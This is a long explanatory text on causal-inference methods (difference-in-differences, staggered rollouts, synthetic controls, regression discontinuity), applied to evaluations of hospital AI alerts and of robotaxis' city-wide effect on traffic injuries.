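Comparing the change at hospitals that adopted the AI with the change over the same period at hospitals that did not removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a bad winter. This is difference-in-differences:

estimate = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals that adopted the alert | 12% | 9% | −3 |
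| Other hospitals | 11% | 10% | −1 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −2 |

The two groups don't need to start with the same death rate. The adopters' rate started one percentage point higher, which would bias a simple comparison of the two groups afterwards, but difference-in-differences subtracts that gap because it is present in both periods. The method assumes that the adopters' rate would have fallen from 12% to 11% without the alert.

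The difference-in-differences counterfactual is valid under three assumptions. Parallel trends means outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI. No anticipation means the AI had no effect before its official start. No spillover means adoption at one hospital did not affect patients at the others.

Suppose the adopters bought their alert during a sepsis campaign that included training sessions, posters and extra nurses. Hospitals often do this, since the same concern about sepsis leads them to fund both. The table keeps the estimate at −2 and shows what the alert's true effect would be in each case.

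| What really happened | True effect of the alert |
| --- | --- |
| The campaign reached all hospitals equally | −2.0 |
| Only the adopters ran the campaign, which by itself cut deaths by 1.5 points | −0.5 |
| Training for the alert began early and had already cut the adopters' "before" rate by 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Doctors who worked at both kinds of hospital took better habits with them, cutting the others' rate by 0.5 | −2.5 |
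| The adopters hired nurses away from the others, whose rate rose by 0.5 as a result | −1.5 |

The second row is the most worrying because the error is large and makes the software look better than it is. Adjusting for patients' characteristics does not correct it, since the campaign changes the care rather than the patients. A researcher can only look for comparison hospitals that ran the campaign without the alert.

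Anticipation is easier to deal with, because researchers can leave out the preparation months. Preparation for COMPOSER began about six months before it went live, with surveys and teaching sessions for nurses, so some of the "before" patients may already have had better care. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (2025), a before-and-after study of software that flags patients at risk of a gut infection, excluded a four-month introduction period for this reason. The study did not compare wards because staff and patients move between them, so new habits on one ward would have spread to the rest.

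Parallel trends can also fail because of when a hospital decides to act. A hospital with a normal death rate of 11% may have an unlucky year at 12%, buy an alert in response, and return to 11% the next year. Comparison hospitals that had no unlucky year show no such fall, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a one-point benefit that the alert did not cause.

The premise also depends on whether change is measured in percentage points or in relative terms. If the other hospitals had gone from 4% to 3%, the estimated effect would still be −2 percentage points. In relative terms, both groups would have improved by a quarter, and the estimated effect would be zero. Researchers have to decide which kind of equal change is plausible before they see the results, and the choice matters most when the two groups start with very different rates.

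### CHARTwatch in Toronto

CHARTwatch, a program that warns staff when a patient on a general medical ward is likely to die or need intensive care, went live at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto in late 2020. *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (Unity Health Toronto, 2024), the hospital's announcement, reported a 26% reduction in unanticipated deaths. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that reviews emergency medicine studies, gives the underlying figures. Deaths on the general wards fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted ratio of 0.74 (interval 0.55 to 1.00). On the heart, kidney and lung wards, which did not have CHARTwatch, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.9%, a ratio of 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28).

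The 26% reduction in deaths is the before-and-after result for CHARTwatch, a ratio of 0.74. Dividing that by the comparison wards' ratio of 0.89 gives a relative difference-in-differences estimate of 0.83, or 17% fewer deaths. If the two ratios are independent, the confidence interval runs from 48% fewer deaths to 32% more. Most of the evidence that CHARTwatch worked disappears once the comparison wards are included, though this doesn't show that it failed.

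The parallel trends assumption is also hard to accept here. Nearly all the "before" data predates the pandemic, and all the "after" data was collected during it. The researchers excluded patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but the pandemic also changed who came to hospital and how many staff looked after them, and it may have affected a lung ward and a general ward differently. The SGEM notes that recording a different outcome for seven patients would have made even the 26% result statistically insignificant, and that four of the study's authors invented the software, which a start-up has since acquired. It concludes that an emergency department should want a randomized trial at several hospitals before relying on the tool.

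### Hospitals that adopt at different times

Large hospital groups usually introduce software in stages, because few people know how to install it and train staff. Researchers like staged rollouts, since hospitals still waiting can serve as controls for those that have started. For many years they analysed such rollouts with one standard regression:

death rate of hospital i in period t = (a constant for hospital i) + (a constant for period t) + β × (1 if the alert is on)

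Economists have since found that β can be badly wrong when the effect changes over time. In this invented case, the death rate would be 12% everywhere without the alert. The alert cuts it by one percentage point in its first period and three in its second, as staff learn to use it.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early hospital (alert from period 2) | 12% | 11% | 9% |
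| Late hospital (alert from period 3) | 12% | 12% | 11% |

The alert saved lives in every period in which it was on. The regression gives β = 0.

This happens because the regression averages two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, the early hospital improved by one point and the late one did not change, so the estimate is −1, which is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, the late hospital switched on its alert and improved by one point, while the early hospital, now the control, improved by two, so the estimate is +1 and the alert looks harmful. The early hospital is a bad control because the effect of its own alert is still growing.

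Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a solution in 2021. They calculate a separate effect for each group of hospitals that adopted at the same date g, in each later period t, and use only hospitals without the AI as controls:

effect(g, t) = (average change from period g − 1 to t among hospitals that adopted at g) − (average change over the same periods among hospitals that have not adopted by t)

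The researcher then averages these effects. If a third hospital never adopts and stays at 12%, the method correctly gives −1 and −3 for the early hospital and −1 for the late one.

Without that third hospital, only the first of the three effects can be calculated, because no untreated hospital is left for comparison in period 3. *An AI-Powered Precision Patient Tracking System for Interdepartmental Patient Identification and Recall* (2026) applies the Callaway–Sant'Anna method to nine hospital departments, all of which had adopted the software by October 2025. It therefore estimates effects only for March to September 2025 and uses the later months only for description. The outcome was the number of outpatients, so the study has no bearing on safety, but it shows how a complete rollout limits the period for which effects can be estimated. Estimating an alert's effect two years after adoption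 requires some hospitals to go without it for those two years.

### Why a flat trend before adoption proves little

Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by testing whether the two groups had similar trends before the AI was deployed. If the test finds no significant difference, they treat the assumption as satisfied. Jonathan Roth argued in *Pretest with Caution* (2022) that these tests often miss differences in trend large enough to distort the result, and that relying on studies because they passed can make the remaining bias worse.

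A test for differing trends before deployment can miss a drift large enough to look like a real benefit. In a realistic example, two groups of hospitals each treat 1,000 sepsis patients a quarter, about 10% of whom die, and one group adopts a sepsis alert. Researchers have eight quarters of data before the alert and four after. For reasons unrelated to the alert, the adopters' death rate falls by 0.25 percentage points per quarter relative to the other group's. A test of the eight earlier quarters would detect this drift less than 25% of the time, but the drift alone would produce a false benefit of 1.5 points, close to the 1.9 points reported for COMPOSER.

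Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed in 2023 that researchers should assume the trends were not quite parallel and work out how much that matters. One version of their method assumes that the departure from parallel trends in each period after adoption was at most M times the largest departure between two neighbouring periods before adoption. If the estimate is −2 points in the first period after adoption and the largest earlier departure was 0.8 points, then with M = 1 the true effect lies between −2.8 and −1.2, before allowing for chance. The range reaches zero at M = 2.5, so the true effect could be zero only if the departure after adoption was at least two and a half times as large as any seen before. With M = 1, departures can add up to 1.6 points by the second period, so an estimate of −2 for that period would put the true effect between −3.6 and −0.4.

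Difference-in-differences needs adequate data from before adoption, which hospital studies often lack. *Hospital Management Models and Cancer Care Outcomes in Brazil* (2026) examined staged management changes that did not involve AI. Its estimates for the quarters before adoption were imprecise and changed direction, and the paper concluded that it had not established parallel trends.

### Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alert

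The largest staged rollout of a hospital prediction tool took place at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) evaluated the tool at 19 hospitals, which switched it on between August 2016 and January 2019. Every hour, the software estimated each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. If the risk was 8% or more, it alerted nurses working remotely, who checked the patient's record and called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and contacted the doctor.

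The comparison group was patients who crossed the threshold at hospitals still waiting for the system. The researchers found them by running the same risk score over old records. Patients crossed the threshold in 43,949 hospital stays, 15,487 of them with the system on. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients with the system on had died, compared with 20.4% of the comparison group. After adjustment for illness, age, hospital and the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system on (confidence interval 10% to 22%).

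The Kaiser study is better than a plain before-and-after comparison because at almost every date some hospitals had the system and others did not. Kaiser also chose the order of the first three hospitals at random, but it scheduled the other 16 for practical and geographic reasons. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) rates the study at moderate risk of bias, since hospitals with better computing or rapid-response teams may have received the system earlier. It gives the COMPOSER study the same rating and puts the TREWS study at serious risk.

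Escobar and colleagues published their counts for each hospital, which allows some further checks. The table groups the hospitals by when they started using the system. The last two columns compare the daily number of patients who crossed the threshold, and the daily number of those patients who died, before and after the system came on. The figures are approximate because the published death rates for each hospital are whole percentages.

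| Hospitals, by start date | Died within 30 days, before | Died within 30 days, after | Patients over the threshold per day | Deaths among them per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 hospitals, August 2016 to December 2017 | 21.4% | 16.4% | +26% | −4% |
| 6 hospitals, March to September 2018 | 20.7% | 14.4% | +21% | −14% |
| 6 hospitals, November 2018 to January 2019 | 19.6% | 11.2% | +31% | −26% |
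| All 19 | 20.4% | 15.8% | +25% | −6% |

The death rate fell at all 19 hospitals. But the number of patients crossing the threshold rose at all of them, by 25% overall, so deaths per day fell much less than deaths per patient. Hospitals may have become busier, but the two periods are centred about 21 months apart at each hospital, so patient numbers would have had to grow by about 13% a year. Escobar and colleagues describe hospitalization rates as falling.

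The system may also have changed which patients were counted. At hospitals where it was on, the researchers calculated extra scores whenever it issued an alert, and they counted a patient if either the live system or the later reconstruction crossed the threshold. At the other hospitals, they had only the reconstruction. The extra chances to cross the threshold would add borderline patients, who lower the death rate just as extra mild cases do after a sepsis alert. However, average severity on admission was almost the same in both groups (97.8 and 98.3 on a scale where higher is sicker), and the analysis adjusted for it.

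An estimate for all ward patients avoids the question because it doesn't depend on who crossed the threshold. Patients who never crossed it accounted for about 70% of all deaths within 30 days, because there were so many of them, and their adjusted risk was 3% lower with the system on (interval 7% lower to 2% higher). Combining this with the result for patients who did cross it gives roughly 7% fewer deaths among all ward patients, with a range of about 3% to 10%. This suggests that the programme did reduce deaths, but by much less than 16%. Escobar and colleagues estimate that it avoided 3.0 deaths per 1,000 ward patients, or 520 a year, although 3.0 per 1,000 of the 153,000 yearly stays they mention comes to about 460.

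The pattern across the rows is also odd, because the hospitals that had the system longest improved least. If staff were learning to use it, those hospitals should have improved most. The last six hospitals seemed to cut deaths by 43% within about three months. A steady improvement in care across the whole company can't explain this pattern, since it would affect each hospital's comparison equally. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers counted missing outcomes as survival. Follow-up seems to have ended with the study in February 2019, so the data would have missed some deaths within 30 days of an alert in the last month, when every hospital had the system. These missed deaths could account for at most about one point of the overall 4.6-point gap, but they would matter more for the last six hospitals, where almost a third of the patients came from that final month.

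The analysis used the standard regression, with a smooth curve for time in place of the period constants, so hospitals that already had the system served as controls for later ones. If the benefit grew over time, this comparison would have understated it. The benefit does not appear to have grown, so the bias could go either way. Nobody has published a reanalysis with the Callaway–Sant'Anna method. Such a reanalysis would have to stop on January 14, 2019, when the last hospital joined.

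Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect of the whole programme, not the software alone. Each hospital also gained round-the-clock rapid-response nurses with no patients of their own, and a team of remote nurses checked that staff followed the plan. The researchers found no changes in treatment, vital-sign checks or care directives that could explain the lower death rate, and they acknowledge that a broad change in the hospitals' culture might be responsible. A hospital that buys a similar score without hiring the nurses has little reason to expect Kaiser's result.

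### Hospital AI rollouts in 2025 and 2026

Taj and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2026 for studies of AI tools that clinicians used on live patients in general medicine. They found three non-randomized studies, of which only Kaiser's was a staged rollout. Newer work outside their criteria mostly uses the plain before-and-after design.

Before-and-after studies of hospital AI most often examine stroke software, which scans brain images for a blocked large artery and alerts the specialists who can remove the clot through a catheter (thrombectomy). *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports faster treatment at one American stroke centre after it installed Viz LVO in July 2020. One author works for the company that sells the software. The study compares 84 thrombectomy patients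 from the two years before installation with 138 from the two years after. It had no comparison hospital, and the whole second period fell in the pandemic. The number of patients also rose by 64%, so the centre may have been treating a different mix of patients or have become quicker with practice.

*Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* (2025) pooled 12 studies with 15,595 patients and found that the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by half a standard deviation. Pooling reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove a bias that the studies share. For example, a general push for faster stroke care would shorten the times at every hospital that compared its own results before and after adopting the software. Shorter times are also only indirect evidence of less harm, although faster thrombectomy does reduce disability.

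*CATalyze-AI* (2026) studies a more informative setting, a Spanish-style network in which local hospitals send stroke patients to a larger centre. All the hospitals had the software before the study began. In November 2023, the larger centre's neurologists became able to see the software's results from the local hospitals and were encouraged to transfer patients whose scans looked suspicious. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of sharing the predictions and acting on them. It can't estimate what the software adds for a network that has none, because the software was already analysing the earlier patients' scans.

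*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (2026) evaluated an alert called BIAlert at one hospital by comparing 6,168 patients from January 2011 to March 2019 with 1,871 from April 2019 to June 2024, excluding the pandemic. Admissions to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%. The midpoints of the two periods are nearly seven years apart, so a background decline of 0.6 percentage points a year would produce the whole change. The researchers also fitted an interrupted time series, which is the right way to address this problem, but with one hospital they still had to assume that the old trend would have continued for five years without the alert.

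A study by Barrett and colleagues of 218 American nursing homes over 11 quarters, described in the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), comes closer to what difference-in-differences requires. All the homes used the same electronic records system, and 94 also had an AI feature built into it. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of the records system, which confounded the result at Trust D in England. But owners who pay for an extra feature may be improving their homes in other ways too. The quality measures also come mainly from assessments of the residents, so if the software changes how staff fill them in, the scores could change even if the care doesn't.

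*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) applies the label "difference-in-differences" to a different kind of comparison. It studies writing assistants that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In a network of emergency departments, two or three clinicians tried the software from April to June 2024, while 248 others worked without it. The pilot users finished their notes 8.6 hours sooner. After the general rollout in March 2025, 166 users finished 3.6 hours sooner than 179 non-users. Subtracting the pilot gap from the later gap gives an estimate of +5.1 hours, which would suggest that the software slowed people down.

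The researchers attribute the result's lack of statistical significance to the tiny pilot group. The larger problem is that the pilot users already had the software in the "before" period, so the calculation compares a few enthusiasts with the much larger group that came later, with no untreated baseline for anyone who adopted it. Fixing this would require each clinician's note times from before that clinician first used the software. Even then, the study would not show whether errors in the drafts harmed patients, because it measured only how long notes took.

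## Synthetic controls and the city-wide effect of robotaxis

A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis wants to know whether fewer people will be hurt on its streets. Crash rates per mile don't measure this total effect. To estimate it, we need to estimate how many injuries a city such as San Francisco would have had without robotaxis. Difference-in-differences needs comparison cities where injuries follow a trend parallel to the one San Francisco would have had without robotaxis, and no single city resembles San Francisco that closely. A synthetic control combines several cities into one comparison.

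### Building a comparison city

Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy. Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller gave it its standard form in 2010. Suppose city 1 gets robotaxis after period T, and cities 2 to J, the donors, do not. Let Yⱼₜ be the injury rate of city j in period t. The researcher chooses one weight for each donor so as to minimise the squared gap before the robotaxis arrive:

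minimise the sum, over all t ≤ T, of (Y₁ₜ − w₂Y₂ₜ − w₃Y₃ₜ − … − w_J Y_Jₜ)²

Every weight must be zero or more, and the weights must add up to 1. The estimated effect in each later period is the gap that opens between the city and its weighted average:

effect in period t = Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + w_J Y_Jₜ)

In this invented example with three cities, the figures are injuries per 100,000 people, and the robotaxis arrive in year 4.

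| Year | City with robotaxis | Donor A | Donor B | Synthetic city (0.25 × A + 0.75 × B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 450 | 600 | 400 | 450 |
| 2 | 460 | 640 | 400 | 460 |
| 3 | 470 | 560 | 440 | 470 |
| 4 | 480 | 640 | 440 | 490 |

Weights of 0.25 on donor A and 0.75 on donor B reproduce the first three years exactly, so the estimated effect in year 4 is 480 − 490 = −10. Difference-in-differences would have given −70 with donor A alone and +10 with donor B alone.

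To judge whether a gap of 10 could be due to chance, the researcher runs placebo tests. Each donor takes a turn as the "treated" city, with a synthetic version built from the other donors. The researcher then divides each city's prediction error after year 3 by its error before. If the real treated city has the largest ratio among 20 cities, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With ten cities, the p-value can't go below 0.1, however large the effect.

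### The Vancouver study

The closest precedent for a robotaxi study is a study of ride-hailing. British Columbia kept Uber and Lyft out of Vancouver until January 2020, mainly to protect the taxi industry. *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024) estimates what would have happened if Uber had entered in 2013, as it had planned. It reverses the usual design by using cities that did get ride-hailing that year as donors, so the synthetic Vancouver has Uber and the real one does not.

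An initial difference-in-differences analysis gave an effect on public transport use of +4.1% with Seattle as the comparison city, +1.8% with Toronto and −3.8% with Portland. The synthetic control gave an interval of −1.3% to +4.1%, which rules out a large effect in either direction.

The method failed on traffic deaths. It put 84% of the weight on St. Paul and 16% on Boston, and across cities the average error before treatment was nearly six times as large as for transport use. The estimated effect rose to 92% more deaths in 2017, and the estimates for 2016 and 2017 were statistically significant. Cairncross and colleagues did not believe these estimates. Ride-hailing made up 5.6% of the miles driven in the core counties of six large US cities in 2018, so for an increase that large, each ride-hail mile would have had to be more than fifteen times as dangerous as an ordinary one. Their interval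 for the average effect runs from 31% fewer deaths to 199% more. With data this noisy, only a greatly exaggerated estimate can reach statistical significance.

### Why nobody has done this for robotaxis

No city-level causal study of robotaxi entry appears to exist as of December 2026. The robotaxi crash studies reviewed in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimate crash rates per mile or compare the mix of crashes.

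One obstacle is that the pool of donor cities is shrinking. Waymo had opened to the public in ten US cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*), and it keeps adding more. A city that gets robotaxis stops being a valid control, because if robotaxis reduce injuries there too, the estimated benefit shrinks. Ride-hailing spread even faster, with Uber or Lyft running its main service in all but four of the 50 biggest urban areas of the US and Canada in less than two years, so Cairncross and colleagues needed a city with a ban.

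The pandemic is a worse problem, because it falls in the years the weights have to match. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025) lists 3,868 police-recorded collisions in 2019, 2,634 in 2020 and 3,349 in 2024. The share of employed residents working from home rose from 7% in 2019 to 46% in 2021, then fell to 24% in 2023. A donor that tracked San Francisco closely until 2019 may have diverged afterwards because its workers returned to offices sooner. Recorded collisions also fell by 32% in 2013 and rebounded in 2014, which looks more like missing reports than safer driving. The weights would have to fit that change too.

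Synthetic difference-in-differences, which Dmitry Arkhangelsky and colleagues published in 2021, solves part of this. It weights the earlier years as well as the cities, so years that resemble the later period count more. It also allows a constant gap between San Francisco and the weighted average of the donor cities, so the comparison can still be usable if San Francisco has a higher injury rate than every donor. The method still needs donors without robotaxis, and it can't correct for a shock that hit only San Francisco.

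### How large an effect to expect

Before looking for an effect in city statistics, it helps to work out how large it could be. Suppose that without robotaxis people would drive M miles in a city and have c crashes per mile. Robotaxis drive s × M miles, and their crash rate is lower by a proportion r, which is 0.82 by Waymo's count. (In the first section, r stood for the rate ratio, and s for the human miles that each robotaxi mile removes.) A share q of the robotaxi miles replaces human driving. Then:

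crashes with robotaxis = (M − q × s × M) × c + s × M × (1 − r) × c

Subtracting M × c, the number of crashes without robotaxis, and dividing by it gives:

proportional change in crashes = s × ((1 − r) − q)

Crashes fall only if q is greater than 1 − r, which for Waymo's 82% reduction is the 0.18 from the first section. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports a 35% reduction for San Francisco from the insurers' study. With that figure, more than 65% of Waymo's miles would have to replace human driving for crashes to fall, though it probably understates Waymo's advantage in the city itself. The share s doesn't affect this threshold, but the whole effect is proportional to s, which is still small everywhere.

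### Empty miles and added traffic

Empty driving lowers q. According to Streetsblog, the Hunter College and Open Plans report estimated that robotaxis in California drive 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York. (The report's safety analysis was withdrawn, but the estimates of empty miles come from different data.) Each passenger mile takes 1.71 miles of driving instead of 1.49, or 14.8% more. If robotaxis replaced only ride-hail trips like those in New York, q would be 1.49 / 1.71 = 0.87. Traffic would rise, but crashes would still fall if robotaxis crashed at least 13% less often per mile.

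Scarce parking could make this worse. Robotaxis in California spend about 58% of their empty time parked, and the report estimates that each percentage-point drop in that share adds 1.5% to their empty miles. If limited kerb space in New York cut the share to 25%, empty miles would rise by half and q would drop to about 0.72. That would worsen congestion, but q would still be far above Waymo's break-even.

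The gap between the two fleets may also have little to do with automation. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which New York ride-hail drivers covered 3.5 miles without a passenger for every 5.1 with one. That is 0.69 empty miles per passenger mile, about the same as Waymo's current ratio in California. Waymo says its share of empty miles is falling as it uses its fleet more efficiently.

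The larger threat to the safety benefit is riders who would otherwise have taken a train or walked. The same 2018 analysis found that ride-hailing in New York added 2.8 miles of driving for each mile of personal driving it removed, which makes q about 0.36. If human ride-hail drivers crash as often as other drivers, r is zero and any q below 1 means more crashes. Robotaxis with Waymo's record would still reduce crashes at a q of 0.36, but only by a quarter as much as at a q of 0.90.

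### San Francisco's arithmetic

San Francisco probably has as large a share of robotaxi traffic as any American city. Based on the shares that Jang gives, Waymo had driven about 16 million driverless miles there before 2025 and about 54 million by the end of that year. It therefore drove about 38 million in 2025, some of them outside the city. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority shows the county's total driving only in a chart, with a scale that ends at 11 million miles a day, and puts current driving about 10% below its level before the pandemic. That suggests roughly 9 million miles a day, or 3.3 billion a year. Robotaxis would then account for about 1.1% of the miles, or 2.2% on city streets if freeways carry half the traffic.

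The table applies the formula to 2,900 injuries a year, about the number the city records, with r = 0.82. The last column instead uses Waymo's own San Francisco figures, without the adjustment for crashes not reported to police. People driving where Waymo drives would have had 4.56 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67.

| What riders would otherwise have done | q | Change in injuries if s is 1.1% | Change in injuries if s is 2.2% | Change in injury crashes, from Waymo's San Francisco rates |
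| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken a human-driven ride-hail car | 0.90 | −23 | −46 | −130 |
| Driven themselves | 0.54 | −11 | −23 | −68 |
| The 2018–2019 ride-hailing mix | 0.25 | −2 | −4 | −18 |
| Taken a train, or stayed at home | 0 | +6 | +11 | +25 |

The last column is much larger for two reasons. Waymo's cars drive on busier streets than average, so the miles they replace are riskier. The formula also gives every mile an equal share of the city's crashes, although most crashes involve two vehicles, so replacing one dangerous driver also spares the people that driver would have hit. But the last column relies on Waymo's San Francisco benchmark, which is open to doubt, and applies it to some suburban miles, so it is best read as an upper estimate.

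Every column leaves out some effects. Extra traffic can slow other drivers down, which might make crashes milder. People who stop walking or cycling no longer risk being hit by a car as pedestrians or cyclists. A robotaxi that drops off a passenger in a bike lane can cause an injury without driving into anyone, for example if the passenger opens a door into a cyclist.

All of these effects, even the −130 in the top row, would be hard to tell from chance by comparing two years. A yearly count of 2,900 typically varies by about 54 by chance, and the difference between two such counts by about 76. A change of up to about 149 in either direction is therefore consistent with no change in risk, and the true range is wider because one crash can injure several people.

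Waymo lists 82.4 million driverless miles in the Bay Area through June 2026, which implies about 29 million in the first half of this year. At that pace, Waymo's rates would predict almost 200 fewer injury crashes in 2026 if every rider would otherwise have taken a human-driven ride-hail car, but only about 27 fewer with the older ride-hailing mix. Statistics for 2026 could therefore distinguish between these two assumptions if nothing else about the city's traffic had changed.

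### Did injuries fail to fall?

In April 2026, Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* argued that Waymo's cities show no safety benefit. Vision Zero is the goal of eliminating traffic deaths and serious injuries. The article's main evidence was that injuries in San Francisco rose by 2.6%, from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. But those counts differ by 11, a rise of 0.4%. A 2.6% rise to 2,907 would have started from about 2,833, so either the percentage or one of the counts is wrong. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* repeated the 2.6% and reversed the comparison of deaths, which Streetsblog had given as 26 in 2023 and 27 in 2025.

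The argument fails with either the correct percentage or 2.6%. A rise of 11 is about a seventh of the typical chance difference between two years, and a difference that large could easily hide an effect of the size in the table. The comparison also lacks a clean "before" year. Streetsblog dates Waymo's start in the city to June 2024, but California let both Waymo and Cruise charge for rides across the whole city, at all hours, from August 2023.

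Traffic counts on San Francisco's streets rose about 4% between 2023 and 2025, and counts of cyclists at rush hour rose by 36% to 42%. If injuries had risen in line with traffic, there would have been about 3,010 in 2025, roughly 100 more than the city recorded. The streets may have become slightly safer, but this doesn't show that Waymo was the cause, because the difference could be due to chance and the city was also redesigning roads and increasing enforcement.

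Streetsblog says the county's congestion report suggests that Waymo may have contributed to the rise in traffic. The Transportation Authority says it is reasonable to expect robotaxis to add traffic, but it has not measured this, and it says the data companies file with the state are too incomplete and redacted to use. If all of Waymo's 38 million miles in 2025 had been extra driving, they would explain a quarter to a half of the 4% rise.

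Phoenix is an even weaker example. Streetsblog notes that pedestrian deaths there rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. The rise is probably too large to be chance, but Waymo was far too small to have caused or prevented it. Waymo's researchers had only 7.1 million driverless miles, from all its cities, to analyse for their 2024 study. At the national rate of roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.08 deaths over that distance.

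Streetsblog is right that nobody has shown a city-wide benefit. Waymo's statement that its cars are "already making roads safer" where they operate goes beyond the per-mile evidence, which can't show how riders would otherwise have traveled. The New Republic more usefully points out that American companies have fewer than 4,000 robotaxis on the road, in a country with 285 million registered vehicles.

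### Why studies of ride-hailing disagreed

Ride-hailing grew far larger than robotaxis have, but its effect on traffic deaths is still in dispute. Barrios and colleagues estimated that it increased deaths by about 3%, while Anderson and Davis estimated a 4% decrease. Cairncross and colleagues collected 12 papers, whose estimates ranged from 25.3% fewer deaths to 3.3% more, with a median of almost exactly zero. Five of the papers found no statistically significant effect. The pooled estimate was 5.4% fewer deaths, which was not significant either.

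Much of the disagreement comes from choices that look minor:

- **Which deaths to count.** Several early studies looked only at drunk-driving deaths, where ride-hailing should help most, and found a decrease or no change. Barrios and colleagues counted all of them.
- **Whether to remove each city's earlier trend.** When Barrios and colleagues left these trends out, they also found fewer alcohol-related deaths. With the trends included, the sign changed.
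- **Which years to include.** Federal records changed how they classify drunk-driving crashes from 2008, so a study that starts before then and one that starts after can measure different things.
- **When ride-hailing "arrived".** Barrios and colleagues used the first Uber or Lyft service of any kind, which in some cities was an expensive limousine service that few people used. Other studies used UberX, the cheap service that came later.
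- **Which cities to compare with.** By 2015, the untreated cities left to compare with New York and Los Angeles were places like Buffalo and Iowa City.

The trends deserve the most suspicion, because including them and leaving them out can bias the estimate in opposite directions. If drunk-driving deaths were already falling in the cities that Uber entered first, the continuing fall would look like a benefit of Uber in a study without trends. But a trend fitted to years that include the 2008 recession, when people drove less, may project too steep a decline, and deaths returning to normal would then look like harm from Uber. Deciding whether to include trends requires a judgment about what would have happened without Uber, which the data on deaths can't settle.

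The dilution formula gives a 3.6% rise in deaths if ride-hail drivers crash as often as everyone else, q is 0.36, and ride-hailing makes up 5.6% of miles. That is close to what Barrios and colleagues found, though partly by luck, since ride-hailing was a smaller share of driving in most of their cities. With the same q and share, deaths would fall by only 2% even if ride-hail drivers never crashed. A 4% fall is possible only if the riders would otherwise have been unusually dangerous drivers, such as people going home drunk from bars.

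That explanation is plausible for Uber but may not apply to robotaxis. In a city that already has ride-hailing, many people who would once have driven home drunk now ride with a sober driver. A robotaxi that replaces that driver prevents only the crashes the driver would have had.

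## Cut-off scores, silent running and randomized trials

In nearly all the comparisons so far, somebody chose which cities, hospitals or patients got the AI, and researchers had to argue that the choice didn't distort the result. Some deployments instead assign the AI by a fixed rule or a lottery, so researchers have much less to justify.

### Patients on either side of a cut-off

Many hospital alerts fire when a risk score reaches a cut-off. If the cut-off is 65, a patient who scores 65.1 gets an alert and a patient who scores 64.9 doesn't, although the two are about equally ill. Regression discontinuity compares such patients. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes of patients below the cut-off and another to those of patients above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off:

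effect at the cut-off = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

Suppose the risk of transfer to intensive care rises steadily with the score and reaches 20% at the cut-off of 65. If the risk for alerted patients starts at 14% there, the alert has cut the risk by six percentage points for patients at the cut-off. Unlike matching, this comparison doesn't require a record of everything that makes one patient sicker than another, because unrecorded differences should also be about equal on the two sides.

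Comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off requires that nobody can manipulate the score. If nurses could raise a worrying patient's score from 64 to 65 by repeating a measurement, the group just above the cut-off would include more of the patients nurses worried about. Researchers check for this by looking for an unusually large number of patients just above the cut-off.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that hundreds of hospitals use. Four general medical units at Stanford Hospital switched on an alert during 2021. When a patient's score reached 65 out of 100, the software alerted the nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist. The units admitted 9,938 patients, but the main estimate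 comes from the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of 65.

| Outcome | Change at the cut-off (percentage points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency team call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest (main outcome) | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Any of these, or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to +2.6 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to +5.6 |
| Main outcome among patients whose scores nobody saw | +2.7 | −3.7 to +9.1 |

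The last row is a placebo test, using patients from before the alert began or from other units. There was no significant jump at 65, as there should not be, though the interval is wide enough to include a false jump of a few points. The researchers also found no pile-up of scores around the cut-off.

The interval for the main result is almost 20 points wide, so the true effect could be very large or negligible. The estimate favoured the alert at every window width from 1 to 15 points, but the interval included zero once the window extended more than nine points either side of 65.

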